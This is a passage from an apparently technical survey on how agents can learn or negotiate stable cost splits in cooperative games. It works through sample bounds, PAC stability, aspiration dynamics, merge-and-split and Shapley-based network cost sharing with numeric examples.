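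Suppose the bills for one or two agents lie between 0 and 10, the coordinator knows the average T for all three, and it accepts a 5 per cent risk of failure. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean, then requires

K = (10² / 2e²) · ln(12 / 0.05)

bills from each of the six smaller coalitions. To be sure of finding the equal split, the coordinator needs e to be no more than half the gap between what a pair pays under that split and its average bill of 8. The observed average could be too low by e, and the coordinator then subtracts e again.

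| Average bill for all three | Gap for each pair under the equal split | Bills needed per coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | about 275 |
| 11 | ⅔ | about 2,500 |
| 11.9 | 1/15 | about 247,000 |
| 12 | 0 | no finite number |

### Why T = 12 cannot be learned

Tran and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid the problem in the last row. Since the three payments must add up to T, the possible splits form a plane. The core is full-dimensional if it covers some area of that plane, as the hexagon at T = 9 and the triangle at T = 11 do. At T = 12, the core is a single point, so it is not full-dimensional. With n agents, a full-dimensional core has n − 1 dimensions. They show that when the core has fewer dimensions, no algorithm can guarantee finding a point in the core with a probability above 80 per cent from a finite number of noisy observations.

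The proof uses two games whose costs are almost identical but whose cores don't overlap. In the example, suppose the average bill for A and B rises from 8 to 8.01 and the average for A and C falls to 7.99. The only stable split changes from (4, 4, 4) to (4, 4.01, 3.99). No split is stable in both games, so a coordinator has to work out which game it is in. If individual bills typically vary by about 1, a pair's average still has a typical error of 0.01 after 10,000 bills, which is as large as the difference the coordinator needs to detect. If the difference were 0.001, it would take about a million bills for the error to shrink to that size. The difference can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of bills is enough for every case.

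The result applies to noisy bills and exact stability. If bills never varied, the coordinator would need to see each of the seven coalitions' bills only once. Even with noise, it can find a split that is almost stable. If each agent's payment is within 0.01 of its share in (4, 4, 4), no pair can gain more than 0.02 by leaving, and a small cost of leaving would keep the agents together.

A full-dimensional core does not by itself give a fixed sample size. Tran and colleagues extend their argument to full-dimensional cores with arbitrarily little room. The same problem starts to appear in the row for 11.9.

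### The Common-Points-Picking algorithm

Sampling every coalition becomes impractical for large groups. Tran and colleagues' algorithm, Common-Points-Picking, samples only the coalitions that form as agents join one at a time, in n orderings. In a convex game, charging each agent the cost it adds when it joins gives a corner of the core, which Tran and colleagues call a marginal vector. Any average of core splits is also in the core, so the coordinator can estimate several corners and return their average.

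Here is how the algorithm works for A, B and C when T = 9:

1. The coordinator chooses three orderings, such as ABC, BCA and CAB.
2. In each round, it takes every ordering in turn and observes a bill for the first agent, the first two and all three. The differences between these bills estimate what each arrival adds.
3. It averages the differences over all rounds. The estimates approach the true corners, which are (6, 2, 1), (1, 6, 2) and (2, 1, 6).
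4. It draws a confidence set around each estimated corner, a region that very probably contains the true one. With bills scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every payment has a margin of b = √(2 ln(nm/δ)/m) after m rounds, where δ sets the accepted risk of error.
5. It applies a stopping test to each corner. It takes the line through the other two estimated corners and moves it towards the first by 2√n · b. The whole confidence set around the first corner must be at least n times that distance from the moved line.
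6. When all three corners pass, it stops and returns their average, which is close to (3, 3, 3).

The test has to allow for every possible position of the true corners within their confidence sets. Each choice of positions gives a slightly different triangle. If the confidence sets are small compared with the triangle, all these triangles share some points, and the average of the estimated corners is one of them. This average must therefore lie inside the true triangle, which is part of the core. With more than three agents, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents replace the lines. Tran and colleagues prove that fewer than n corners cannot guarantee any shared points.

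The proof that the algorithm finishes in a reasonable number of rounds assumes that the game is strictly convex. An agent must add at least ς more saving to a larger group than to any smaller group inside it, for some fixed ς above 0. The coordinator must also know the average value of the grand coalition, although it doesn't need to know ς. Under these assumptions, the algorithm returns a point in the expected core with probability at least 1 − δ after at most

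O(n¹⁵ · log(n/(δς)) / ς⁴)

observations. The O means that the formula omits a constant factor. This bound applies when the orderings are one starting order and the n − 1 orders obtained by swapping two neighbours in it. If the coordinator instead rotates one order, as in the steps above, the bound becomes

O(n⁵ · c⁴ · log(nc/(δς)) / ς⁴)

where c is larger when the corners form a narrower shape. Tran and colleagues could not prove a general limit on c. In simulations of 20,000 random games for each of several group sizes up to 1,000 agents, it mostly stayed below 30.

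The choice of orderings matters even with three agents. At T = 9, the rotations give a triangle with a height of 5.6, while the orders ABC, BAC and ACB give one whose smallest height is 1.07. If all bills lie between 0 and 10 and δ is 0.05, the stopping test needs about 21,000 rounds with the rotations and about 736,000 with the other orders.

Each round uses nine bills, so even the rotations need about 190,000 bills. The simpler method of sampling all six smaller coalitions needs about 1,650, so Common-Points-Picking is a poor choice for three agents. Its advantage is that the number of bills it needs grows more slowly as agents are added. Tran and colleagues' simulations of 2 to 10 agents showed growth close to the second bound. But ten agents have only 1,023 coalitions, so these simulations do not show how large a group must be before the algorithm is worth using. The number of observations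 the best possible algorithm would need is also unknown.

### What strict convexity is for

Strict convexity rules out some ordinary prices. If the server from the first section has no volume discount or congestion, T is 10 and each agent after the first adds the same saving of 4. The game is then convex but not strictly convex, so the bounds do not apply. The algorithm can still work, because the rotations give the corners (6, 2, 2), (2, 6, 2) and (2, 2, 6), which form a large triangle. But with the orders ABC, BAC and ACB, two of the corners coincide, the triangle collapses to a line, and the test may not stop. Tran and colleagues simulated games without strict convexity, using rotations, and found that the number of samples grew more slowly than exponentially.

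At T = 11, the game is not convex, but its core is a triangle with enough room for the simpler method to find a stable split. Strict convexity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a core with room in it. Common-Points-Picking loses its guarantee because the marginal vectors, such as (6, 2, 3), lie outside the core. Their average is the equal split, which is stable only because the agents are interchangeable.

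In a less symmetric game, the algorithm can return an unstable split. In Airiau's example from the first section, the pairs save 90, 80 and 70. If the total saving rises from 120 to 123, the core contains a range of divisions, including (51, 41, 31). The rotations give an average of (44⅓, 44⅓, 34⅓), so A and B together receive 88⅔ when they could save 90 on their own. The stopping test would still pass, because it checks the size of the triangle and not whether the game is convex. A coordinator needs another reason to believe the game is convex, such as knowing how the supplier sets its prices.

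### Guarantees for the next set of bills

A split in the expected core can still be unstable on a particular day. Pantazis, Fabiani and colleagues estimate how often this will happen, and their method doesn't assume a particular distribution of costs. Their coordinator has K past records, each giving the value of every coalition under the conditions at the time. The records must be independent draws from one distribution, and the grand coalition's value must be fixed. The scenario core is the set of splits that would have been stable in all K records.

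Usually only a few records determine the scenario core, because for each coalition only its most attractive past result matters. Let s be the smallest number of records that would produce the same scenario core. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that the next draw makes any split in the scenario core unstable is at most ε(s). One formula that satisfies the theorem is

ε(s) = 1 − [β / (K · C(K, s))]^(1/(K−s))

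where C(K, s) is the number of ways to choose s records from K. The guarantee is therefore strongest when there are many records but only a few of them matter.

Pantazis, Fabiani and colleagues tested this on four agents whose grand coalition was worth 17.3. The value of each smaller coalition varied by up to 0.5 in either direction. They used between 200 and 2,000 records and set β to 0.0001. At most four records mattered, so the formula bounds the probability of instability at about 15 per cent with 200 records and 2 per cent with 2,000. In every case, the rate of instability over a million test draws was below the bound.

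They then let the values vary by up to 1.5, which left the scenario core empty once there were enough records. In such cases, their method relaxes the conditions by the smallest total amount that makes a split possible, and gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of instability. More records barely improved the stability of these splits, if at all, because each new extreme value required further relaxation. The expected core was still not empty, because dividing the 17.3 as (4, 4.4, 4.1, 4.8) gives every group more than its average value. Co-investment models can also aim for a split that is always stable or one that is stable on average. *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (2025) defines a robust core for partners with uncertain revenue and proves that the game with average revenues always has a core.

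These guarantees require full information, so each record must include the costs of coalitions that did not form. A coordinator with only its own past bills would need a reliable way to simulate the missing costs. The guarantees also fail if prices drift, because the next draw then comes from a different distribution. Agents may also hold private samples and therefore disagree about which splits are stable, much as agents with different beliefs do in the Bayesian core. *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (2023) studies this case and derives guarantees for the splits that satisfy everyone's samples.

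### When only some coalitions have been seen

PAC methods do without data on most coalitions. Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, assume that a coalition's value never varies but that the coordinator knows it only for a random sample of coalitions. In terms of costs, a split x is ε-probably stable if

Pr[x(S) ≤ c(S)] ≥ 1 − ε

where x(S) is what the members of S pay in total and S is a coalition drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

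Balcan and colleagues use a linear program to find the payments that would collect the most money without charging any sampled coalition more than its own bill. The coordinator can reduce the payments if they total more than the actual bill, and the operator has to cover any shortfall with a subsidy. Balcan and colleagues prove that the method works with a moderate number of samples for any game, and that the subsidy is never larger than the one needed to stabilise the game against all coalitions. At T = 13, a coordinator that has seen every pair needs a subsidy of 1, the same as in the first section.

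The guarantee gives little assurance about coalitions that rarely or never appear in the data. Suppose T is 12, and the coordinator has seen only the three single agents and the pair A and B. It can charge A and B 3 each and C 6 without overcharging any group it has seen. But A and C then pay 9 in total, and could buy together for 8. If the distribution never produces that pair, the split still counts as perfectly PAC stable. Balcan and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that past coalitions are a reasonable guide to which ones will form. Their argument is less convincing when the agents can calculate for themselves, because a split that overcharges A and C gives them a new reason to form a pair.

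*Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) computes payments directly from sampled costs, without first estimating the whole cost function. It also shows that no method can always strengthen PAC stability into a guarantee that holds with probability one, even if the payments only have to satisfy the core conditions approximately.

When no split is stable, the coordinator can aim for the least core. This is the set of splits that minimise the largest amount by which any group is overcharged. At T = 13, that amount is ⅔, and the equal split achieves it. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You’ll Love the Core*, prove that sampling can approximate the least core efficiently. Benmerzoug and Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, a replication of that work, give the number of samples as

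O((n + log(1/Δ)) / δ²)

where δ is the proportion of coalitions that may violate the conditions and Δ is the probability that the method fails. For 20 agents, with both set to 0.05, this is about 9,200 times a constant, compared with more than a million coalitions. If the samples are drawn uniformly, however, 5 per cent of all coalitions is about 52,000 groups that may still have a reason to leave. Agents looking for a better deal need to find only one of them.

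More recent work has applied these methods to machine learning. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) samples coalitions to divide credit among agents that learn as a team, and its bound also grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) treats individual training examples as the players, with a limit of 50,000 value calculations. Removing the examples that the least core ranked highest damaged the retrained models more than removing those that the Shapley value ranked highest. The shares can therefore identify important contributors, but the experiment does not test stability because training examples cannot leave a coalition.

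### When the coordinator can choose only the groups

Balcan and colleagues' result covers every game because the coordinator can adjust the shares. If a fixed rule sets the shares, the coordinator can choose only the partition, and the result no longer holds. Sliwinski and Zick, in *Learning Hedonic Games*, call a partition PAC stable if a randomly drawn coalition is unlikely to make all its members strictly better off than they are in the partition. For several kinds of game, they compare predicting the agents' payoffs with finding a PAC stable partition.

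| How an agent judges a coalition | Can payoffs be learned? | Can a PAC stable partition be found? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of its values for the other members | yes | no |
| Average of its values for the members | yes | no |
| Its least preferred member | yes | no |
| Its favourite member, then smaller size | yes | yes, if payoffs are informative enough |
| Its favourite subgroup, then smaller size | no | yes, if payoffs are informative enough |

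Learning payoffs is not enough because a proposed partition may contain coalitions that were never in the data. In one of Sliwinski and Zick's examples, five agents form a ring, and the data cover only the five pairs of neighbours. Each agent values one neighbour at 2 and the other at 1. If every agent values its two non-neighbours at −4, no partition is stable, because at least one of the five pairs would break up any partition the coordinator proposes. If those unseen values are zero or higher, the grand coalition is stable. The data are identical in both cases, so the coordinator cannot know whether to propose the grand coalition or report that no partition is stable.

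This is similar to Tran and colleagues' argument about T = 12, except that here missing data cause the problem rather than noise. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) turns the argument into a general requirement. If two games fit the same observations and at least one has a partition that none of the observed coalitions would break up, they must share such a partition. Otherwise, no algorithm can find a PAC stable partition for every game of that kind.

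Noise also makes a stable split harder to find. In *Learning Noisy Hedonic Games*, Trivedi and Hemachandra (2021) consider two agents and inflate each coalition's value by a fixed factor with probability p. If both agents appear to prefer working together, the probability that they really do can fall to about 62 per cent when p is near one half.

A split that only has to withstand moves by single agents can be found with less data. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) studies a coordinator that has a fixed dataset and cannot try new coalitions. With semi-bandit feedback, the more detailed of the two kinds it considers, the data must cover the partitions that could result when one agent moves. The paper proves that no weaker condition is enough, however large the dataset. With bandit feedback, its guarantee needs a stricter condition.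 For every such move from some Nash stable partition, the data must be at least as informative as a large sample of the resulting partition.

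## Negotiating shares by trial and error

The methods in the previous section rely on a coordinator that collects the bills and announces a split. Agents with different owners may have no coordinator that all of them trust. They can still reach a stable split by making each other offers if each agent knows or can calculate how much a group would save. They have to learn how much of the saving the others demand.

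*Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games* (Hamed and Shamma, 2023) introduces the Coalition Proposal algorithm for this setting. Each agent tracks its coalition, if it has one, and its aspiration, which is the saving it currently demands. An agent without a coalition is called free. Aspirations are multiples of a fixed step, δ.

### One proposal at a time

Every round of the algorithm works as follows:

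1. Chance picks one agent, and that agent picks a group of others at random, with every group equally likely.
2. The members of the group tell the proposer their aspirations.
3. The proposer adds up these aspirations and its own, plus one step. If the group would save at least this much, the coalition forms and the proposer's aspiration rises by one step. Any old coalition that loses a member dissolves.
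4. If the group would save less, the proposal fails. A free proposer then lowers its aspiration by one step, though never below what it saves alone. A proposer that has partners keeps its aspiration.

In this example, agents A, B and C have a joint bill of T = 11. A single agent saves nothing, a pair saves 4 and all three save 7. The step is 1, and all three agents start free, with aspirations of 3, 2 and 3.

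| Round | Proposal | Saving needed | Saving available | Aspirations of A, B, C afterwards | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B to A | 6 | 4 | 3, 1, 3 | none |
| 2 | A to B | 5 | 4 | 2, 1, 3 | none |
| 3 | A to B | 4 | 4 | 3, 1, 3 | {A, B} |
| 4 | C to B | 5 | 4 | 3, 1, 2 | {A, B} |
| 5 | C to B | 4 | 4 | 3, 1, 3 | {B, C} |
| 6 | A to B and C | 8 | 7 | 2, 1, 3 | {B, C} |
| 7 | B to A and C | 7 | 7 | 2, 2, 3 | {A, B, C} |

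After round 7, the agents pay 4, 4 and 3, and the process is in an absorbing state, meaning one it can never leave. Every proposal fails because a new pair would need a saving of at least 5 and the grand coalition would need a saving of 8. Since all three agents have partners, none lowers its aspiration after a failure.

With steps of 1, the agents can end in any of six core splits: the three orderings of (2, 2, 3) and the three of (1, 3, 3). In each, some pair receives exactly the 4 that it could save without the third agent, so even the smallest rise in the joint bill would give that pair a reason to leave. The equal split tolerates larger errors, and steps of ⅓ would make it possible, but the algorithm does not favour it over the other core splits.

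### Endless regrouping

If T is 13, all three agents together save only 5 and no split is stable. Suppose A and B have formed a pair and save 2 each, while C is free and demands 2. C proposes a pair to A. The pair would need to save 5, so the proposal fails and C lowers its aspiration to 1. When C proposes again, the pair needs to save only 4, so it forms and C's aspiration returns to 2. B is now free and demands 2, as C did, and can regain a partner in the same way.

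The grand coalition can also form, but it doesn't last. If C's aspiration falls to 0, C can bring all three together with savings of 2 each for A and B and 1 for itself. A and C then receive 3 between them but could save 4 as a pair, so A can propose that pair and raise its own aspiration to 3. The same problem arises however the three agents divide the 5, because some pair always receives less than the 4 it could save on its own.

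Hamed and Shamma prove that the process never settles when the core is empty. If every agent is in a coalition, some group always saves enough to raise a member's aspiration. If an agent is free and demands more than it would save alone, its next proposal changes its aspiration, whether the proposal succeeds or fails. The agents cannot tell from the regrouping whether no stable split exists or they have not found one yet.

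### Why the process reaches the core

Hamed and Shamma prove that the process reaches the core with probability one if the core is not empty. In a core solution, each coalition distributes exactly what it saves among its members, and no group of agents could save more by forming its own coalition than its members receive in total. As in Airiau's version of the core, the agents may divide into coalitions in any way.

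The proof picks one core solution as a target and adds up the gaps between the agents' aspirations and their target shares. It then shows that some sequence of proposals always closes these gaps:

- Suppose some group demands less than it could save. The target gives every group at least what it could save, so at least one member demands less than its target share. If that member proposes the group, it succeeds and moves one step closer.
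- Suppose there is no such group, but the aspirations add up to more than the agents can save in any partition. The members of existing coalitions demand no more in total than the target gives them, so some free agent must demand more than its target share. Its next proposal fails, and it moves one step closer.
- Suppose the aspirations add up to exactly the largest possible saving and no group can do better. They already form a core split, but some coalitions may be missing. A free agent proposes its coalition from the target, fails and lowers its aspiration by one step. It then proposes the same coalition again, succeeds and returns to its old aspiration.

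From the example's starting aspirations of 3, 2 and 3, the agents can reach the core in three rounds. A makes any proposal and its aspiration drops to 2, makes another and it drops to 1, then proposes the grand coalition and it returns to 2. This sequence has a probability of 1 in 108. The agents can also reach the core from every other state, with a probability above some fixed minimum, so if the rounds continue without limit, they eventually reach it and stay there.

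### What the theorem assumes

The proposer has to know whether a group can afford its members' aspirations, so the agents must know the bills from the start and learn only each other's demands. Agents that don't know the bills would first have to estimate them, with the difficulties described in the previous section. If they believe T is 11 when it is 13, they may settle on payments of 4, 4 and 3 and end up 2 short. At T = 12, no method can guarantee a stable split from noisy bills, but with known bills and steps of 1, the process ends at (4, 4, 4), the only stable split.

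The step must also be small enough for a core split to lie on the grid. Suppose any two or three of four agents save 1, and all four together save 2. The only core split gives each agent a saving of ½. With steps of 1, the agents can represent every group's total saving but not this split, so they regroup forever, as if the core were empty. Steps of ½ solve the problem, but a designer who does not know the core may not know which step to choose. Smaller steps are safer but take more rounds.

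Choosing partners at random is very slow in large groups. An agent with 19 others can choose from 524,288 sets of partners, including no partners at all. If the only stable arrangement is the grand coalition, the agents would need 524,288 rounds on average to propose it once, and the proposal might then fail.

The theorem also assumes that every agent follows the rule, although an agent may do better by breaking it. Suppose T is 11 and C refuses to demand less than 3. C may end up with 3, the most that any core split allows it. But A and B may first form a pair and save 2 each. The grand coalition would then need a saving of 8, so C is left out with nothing. If C had followed the rule, it would have lowered its demand to 2, and could then have formed the grand coalition and saved 3.

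### Simulations

Hamed and Shamma tested the algorithm on ten agents that could take on 20 tasks scattered over a 9 × 9 grid. Each task required some of five features, and each agent had some of them. A coalition that covered a task's requirements earned the task's value minus the distance its members had to travel. The agents proposed only coalitions with a positive value, to avoid pointless negotiation. Only about half of the random layouts had a non-empty core, so the agents would often have no stable solution to find.

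The comparison with other methods covered 50 layouts with a stable solution and 50 chosen without that condition. Hamed and Shamma measured performance as the sum of the agents' aspirations divided by the largest total value they could achieve. This can overstate what the agents have obtained, because it includes the demands of free agents. In the run above, for example, the aspirations add up to 8 at the start, although no agent has a partner and the three can save at most 7. Hamed and Shamma suggest that in layouts with an empty core, the agents may still cycle close to the best total, so an operator could stop the negotiation after a set time and use the coalitions that exist then.

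In another test, some of the messages telling agents that their coalition had dissolved were lost. Agents that wrongly believed they still had partners did not lower their aspirations after a failed proposal. Total aspirations therefore rose faster at first, and could still reach the optimum when only a small share of messages was lost. However, part of the early rise may have been demands that no coalition was meeting, and the convergence guarantee does not apply when messages are lost.

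### Best replies that stop too early

*Dynamic coalition formation and the core* (Arnold and Schwalbe, 2002) studies agents that look for the best deal available instead of making random proposals. An earlier version under the same title (Dieckmann and Schwalbe, 1998) sets out the rule. In each round, every agent has some chance of revising its choice. It sees all current coalitions and demands, and it can stay, join another coalition or go alone. It chooses the option that would leave it the largest saving after the other members receive what they demand, and it demands that whole amount. If a coalition's members demand more than it saves, each gets only what it could have had alone.

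These best replies can stop outside the core. At T = 11, suppose the grand coalition has formed and A saves 5 while B and C save 1 each. B and C pay 10 in total, though they could buy together for 8. But each can only join an existing coalition or go alone, so neither can create the pair, and going alone would save nothing. For the same reason, the grand coalition can persist at T = 13, where the core is empty.

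Best replies can also cycle. If T is 14, then a pair saves 4 and a third member adds nothing. Suppose A takes the whole 4 from its pair with B. B then leaves to join C and demands 4. A, now alone, lowers its demand to 0, so C has a reason to leave B, join A and demand 4.

Dieckmann and Schwalbe solve both problems, as long as the core is not empty, by letting agents experiment. An agent occasionally tries one of its options at random, even at a temporary loss, if it belongs to a group that could save more than its members now demand. B can leave the grand coalition and spend a round alone, and C can then join B. The agents stop experimenting when no such group remains, so the process can settle only in the core. They prove that it reaches the core with probability one whenever the core is not empty. They also extend the model to cases in which a coalition's value depends on how the other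 agents group themselves, as when several coalitions crowd the same server.

This method needs more information than the Coalition Proposal algorithm. To tell when to experiment, agents must know what every group would save and what every other agent demands. Hamed and Shamma also point out that searching all possible coalitions for the best reply takes a lot of computation. In their simulations, best reply without experimentation settled very quickly, but sometimes outside the core.

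### When demands settle but coalitions do not

Montero and Possajennikov (2023), in *“Greedy” demand adjustment in cooperative games*, let an agent propose any group, including one that does not yet exist. In each round, a randomly chosen agent finds the group that would leave it the most after the other members receive their demands. The agent demands that amount, and the coalition forms, then dissolves at the end of the round.

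The process converges to demands where no group could save more than its members demand, and each agent can find at least one group that can meet its demand. These groups may not all be able to form at once. In a convex game, all such demands are in the core, but at T = 11, demands of 0, 4 and 4 meet both conditions without being in the core. B and C can each get 4 by pairing with A, but A can pair with only one of them at a time.

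To see which demands last, Montero and Possajennikov add rare errors in which an agent usually demands more than it can get. They then look for stochastically stable states, where the process still spends a share of its time as the error rate approaches zero. Suppose A, which both of the others need, raises its demand from 0 to 2. If B adjusts next, it does best by pairing with A and saving 2. C then does best by forming the grand coalition and saving 3. The agents have reached (2, 2, 3), which is in the core. Montero and Possajennikov prove that for three agents, when the core is not empty, its splits are the only stochastically stable states.

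They also predict what happens when the core is empty. At T = 13, the only stochastically stable demands are 2 for each agent. Any two agents can meet their demands by pairing up, but the third is always left out. The agents therefore settle on how much to demand but not on whom to partner with. If each agent is left out equally often, it pays 4⅔ on average, compared with 4⅓ if all three split the bill of 13 equally.

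The result for non-empty cores does not carry over to larger groups. In one example, two agents have right gloves, three have left gloves, and each matching pair is worth 1. In the core, the owners of the scarcer right gloves receive everything. But every division that gives all left-glove owners the same share, and all right-glove owners the rest, withstands a single upward error. The process can therefore stay outside the core for a long time.

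### Which stable split the agents reach

In most games with a core, many splits are stable, and the agents care which one they get. The Coalition Proposal algorithm and best reply with experimentation leave the choice among them to chance. In *Dynamic Coalitional TU Games* (2011), each agent keeps a proposed split for the whole group and bargains with its neighbours. The proposals converge with probability one to a single core split, but which one is also random.

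*Recontracting and stochastic stability in cooperative games* (Newton, 2012) describes a different process, which is guaranteed to converge to the core without requiring convexity or random errors. According to Montero and Possajennikov, this works because agents can change their strategies jointly, which B and C could not do under best reply. Newton also shows that for a common class of utility functions, the stochastically stable splits are those that make the worst-off agent as well off as possible. At T = 11, that would be the equal split, under which every pair also does strictly better by staying than by leaving.

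In less symmetric games, helping the worst-off agent can use up this margin. In Airiau's example with a total saving of 123, C saves the least in every core split. Under Newton's criterion, C would get 33, the most the core allows. A and B would then get 90 between them, no more than they could save without C.

In *Evolutionary dynamics and equitable core selection in assignment games* (Nax and Pradelski, 2012), agents need less information because they don't have to know each other's payoffs or strategies, but the class of games is narrower. In an assignment game, agents belong to two sides, such as buyers and sellers, and all gains come from pairs with one member from each side. Two agents meet at random and make bids based on their aspirations, sometimes asking for more. They form a pair if both expect to gain. Single agents occasionally lower their demands to attract a partner. The core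 of an assignment game is never empty, so agents don't keep regrouping endlessly for lack of a stable split.

Suppose X has spare capacity on a server. Sharing it with Y would save 10, and sharing with Z would save 6. In the core, X shares with Y and receives between 6 and 10 of the saving, since X and Z could do better together if X received less than 6. When small shocks affect the agents' payoffs, Nax and Pradelski find that the process favours the midpoint of this range, 8 for X and 2 for Y. Each partner then saves 2 more than it would with its best alternative, whereas a split close to either end of the range would leave one partner with almost no reason to stay.

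Assignment games also offer the best evidence on how quickly agents can reach the core. In *Evolutionary dynamics and fast convergence in the assignment game*, Pradelski proves that a related process gets there in polynomial time, even though agents know nothing about each other's payoffs or actions. The number of steps therefore grows much more slowly with the size of the market than it can when agents choose at random among all possible groups. The result does not cover A, B and C, because any two of them can pair up and all three can buy together.

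Agents can also negotiate without knowing one another's payoffs in games with larger coalitions. *Uncoupled Aspiration Adaptation Dynamics Into the Core* (Nax, 2019) describes agents that observe their own payoffs and the others' past actions. They reach the core in finite time with probability one if it is not empty, and otherwise cycle through all the coalitions forever. In *Equity dynamics in bargaining without information exchange* (Nax, 2015), agents that bargain over a single total see only their own payoffs. They split it almost equally most of the time, although every possible split still occurs occasionally.

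| Process | What an agent must know | If the core is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Proposal | savings and aspirations of the group it proposes | coalitions and demands keep changing |
| Best reply with experimentation | all groups' savings, all demands and current coalitions | no resting point |
| Greedy adjustment with errors | all groups' savings and all demands | with three agents, demands settle but coalitions do not |
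| Nax's aspiration adaptation | its own payoffs and others' past actions | endless cycle through all coalitions |
| Nax and Pradelski's pairing process | its own payoffs and the bids it meets | does not arise |

### Merging and splitting

Engineers also use coalition games to model cooperating devices in communication networks, a subject covered in *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (Bacci, Lasaulce and colleagues, 2015). In the usual form of merge-and-split, a common procedure in this field, coalitions merge or split if at least one member gains and none loses. A fixed rule, such as equal shares, determines what each member would pay, so the agents decide only whether to merge or split.

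With fixed shares, this procedure always ends, even when the core is empty. Each merger or split raises the total saving of the agents involved and leaves the others' savings unchanged, so the total across all agents rises every time. This means no partition can repeat, and the procedure must end because there are only finitely many partitions.

The final coalitions can depend on the order in which agents merge. Suppose T is 13 and the agents share bills equally. If all three merge at once, they stay together, because C would be worse off if A and B split off. If A and B merge first, they turn C away, as in the first section, and the total bill is 14 instead of 13.

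At T = 13, merge-and-split settles and free bargaining cannot, because under merge-and-split every partner can veto a split that would hurt it. The grand coalition lasts only as long as someone enforces that veto, since A and B could each save another ⅓ by leaving together.

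## Choosing a group when the splitting rule is fixed

Many platforms, unlike merge-and-split, don't let partners block a departure that would hurt them. These platforms split each group's bill by a fixed rule, and an agent decides only which group to join. The rule affects which groups last and how much the agents pay in total.

### Equal, proportional and Shapley splits

Suppose A and B still pay 6 each alone and 8 together, as in the first section. Their possible partner is now D, a heavier user that pays 15 alone. D and either A or B pay a total of 20, and all three together pay 21. Buying as a group of three is the cheapest arrangement, since every other grouping costs at least 23. The table compares an equal split, a split in proportion to what each agent would pay alone, and the Shapley value.

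| Rule | A, B and D pay together | Nash stable partition | Core stable partition | Bill if core stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7, 7, 7 | none | {A, B}, {D} | 23 |
| Proportional | 4⅔, 4⅔, 11⅔ | {A, B, D} | {A, B}, {D} | 23 |
| Shapley | 3½, 3½, 14 | {A, B, D} | {A, B, D} | 21 |

Under the equal split, D wants to join A and B because its payment would fall from 15 to 7. A would then pay 7, but it could pay 6 by leaving. After A leaves, B and D pay 10 each, so B rejoins A to pay less, and D follows them again. If A and B can refuse entry, they stay a pair and D buys alone.

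Under the proportional split, A no longer gains by leaving on its own. However, A and B pay 4 each as a pair and 4⅔ each with D, so they still gain by leaving together. Under the Shapley value, D pays most of the cost it adds, and A and B are better off with D.

Part of this result is general. The grand coalition is always one of the cheapest arrangements, and it is Nash stable under both a proportional split and the Shapley value because neither rule charges an agent more than the stand-alone cost it would pay if it left alone. This holds for a proportional split because the joint bill never exceeds the sum of the stand-alone costs, and for the Shapley value because an agent's arrival never adds more than its stand-alone cost. An equal split can charge light users more than their stand-alone costs.

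The Shapley value does not always prevent groups from leaving, as the case of A, B and C at T = 13 showed. In *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers*, Cho and Yi (2011) find a similar problem in services where users lend their computers to help companies distribute video. The Shapley value can keep everyone together when there is one company, but it lies outside the core when there are several companies with concave cost functions. Applying the Shapley value within each group can also make the groups form and dissolve in a cycle.

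### Why improving moves stop

Suksompong's potential function, described in the first section, covers payments that depend only on group size. The Shapley value has a potential function even when agents differ. A group's potential is the sum of what each member pays at the moment it joins, when members join one at a time.

If A joins first, then B, then D, their Shapley payments on joining are 6, 4 and 14, which total 24. If D joins first, then A, then B, the payments are 15, 5½ and 3½, which also total 24. A group's total never depends on the joining order, so the potential of a partition can be defined as the sum of its groups' totals. The potential is 27 when all three agents are apart, 25 when only A and B are together, and 24 when all three are together. When D joins the pair, its payment falls from 15 to 14, and the potential falls by the same amount. As in the first section, improving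 moves must therefore end at a Nash stable partition.

An equal split fails this test because the same two orders give different totals, 6 + 4 + 7 = 17 and 15 + 10 + 7 = 32. The group therefore has no single total, and D can keep following A and B forever.

### Sharing the links of a network

Potential functions can also limit the total bill. The standard example is the network cost-sharing game of Anshelevich and colleagues, whose results *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (2012) restates. Each agent chooses a route between two points, such as a data store and a server. Every link has a fixed price c_e, which its k_e users split equally, so an agent can share different links with different partners. Agent i pays

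Σ c_e / k_e

over the links e on its route. Because a link costs the same whoever uses it, the equal split is also the Shapley value for that link. The potential is

Φ = Σ c_e H(k_e), where H(k) = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/k

and the sum is over all links in use. An agent that joins a link with two users pays a third of its price, which is exactly what it adds to the potential.

The number H(k) is called the k-th harmonic number. It grows about as slowly as the natural logarithm of k, reaching 2.93 for ten agents and 5.19 for a hundred. The potential is never less than the total bill and never more than H(n) times the bill, where n is the number of agents. This leads to a bound in three steps:

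1. Start from the cheapest possible set of routes, with total bill C. Its potential is at most H(n) × C.
2. Let the agents make improving moves, one at a time. The potential falls with every move until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its route alone.
3. The bill at this equilibrium is at most its potential, which is at most H(n) × C.

The price of stability is the ratio of the best equilibrium's bill to the lowest possible bill. The argument shows that this ratio is at most H(n). It also suggests that an operator can get within this bound by proposing the cheapest routes and letting the agents adjust from there.

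An example with four agents shows how the cheapest arrangement can be unstable. Suppose the agents can share a link that costs 12.1 or use their own private links, which cost 12, 6, 4 and 3. If all four share, each pays 3.025, so the agent whose private link costs 3 leaves. The other three then pay 4.03 each, so the agent whose private link costs 4 leaves. The remaining two leave one after the other for the same reason. In the only equilibrium, all four use their private links and pay 25 in total, which is about 2.07 times the cheapest total and just below H(4), which is 2.08. Examples of this kind show that the bound can't be improved for networks with one-way links.

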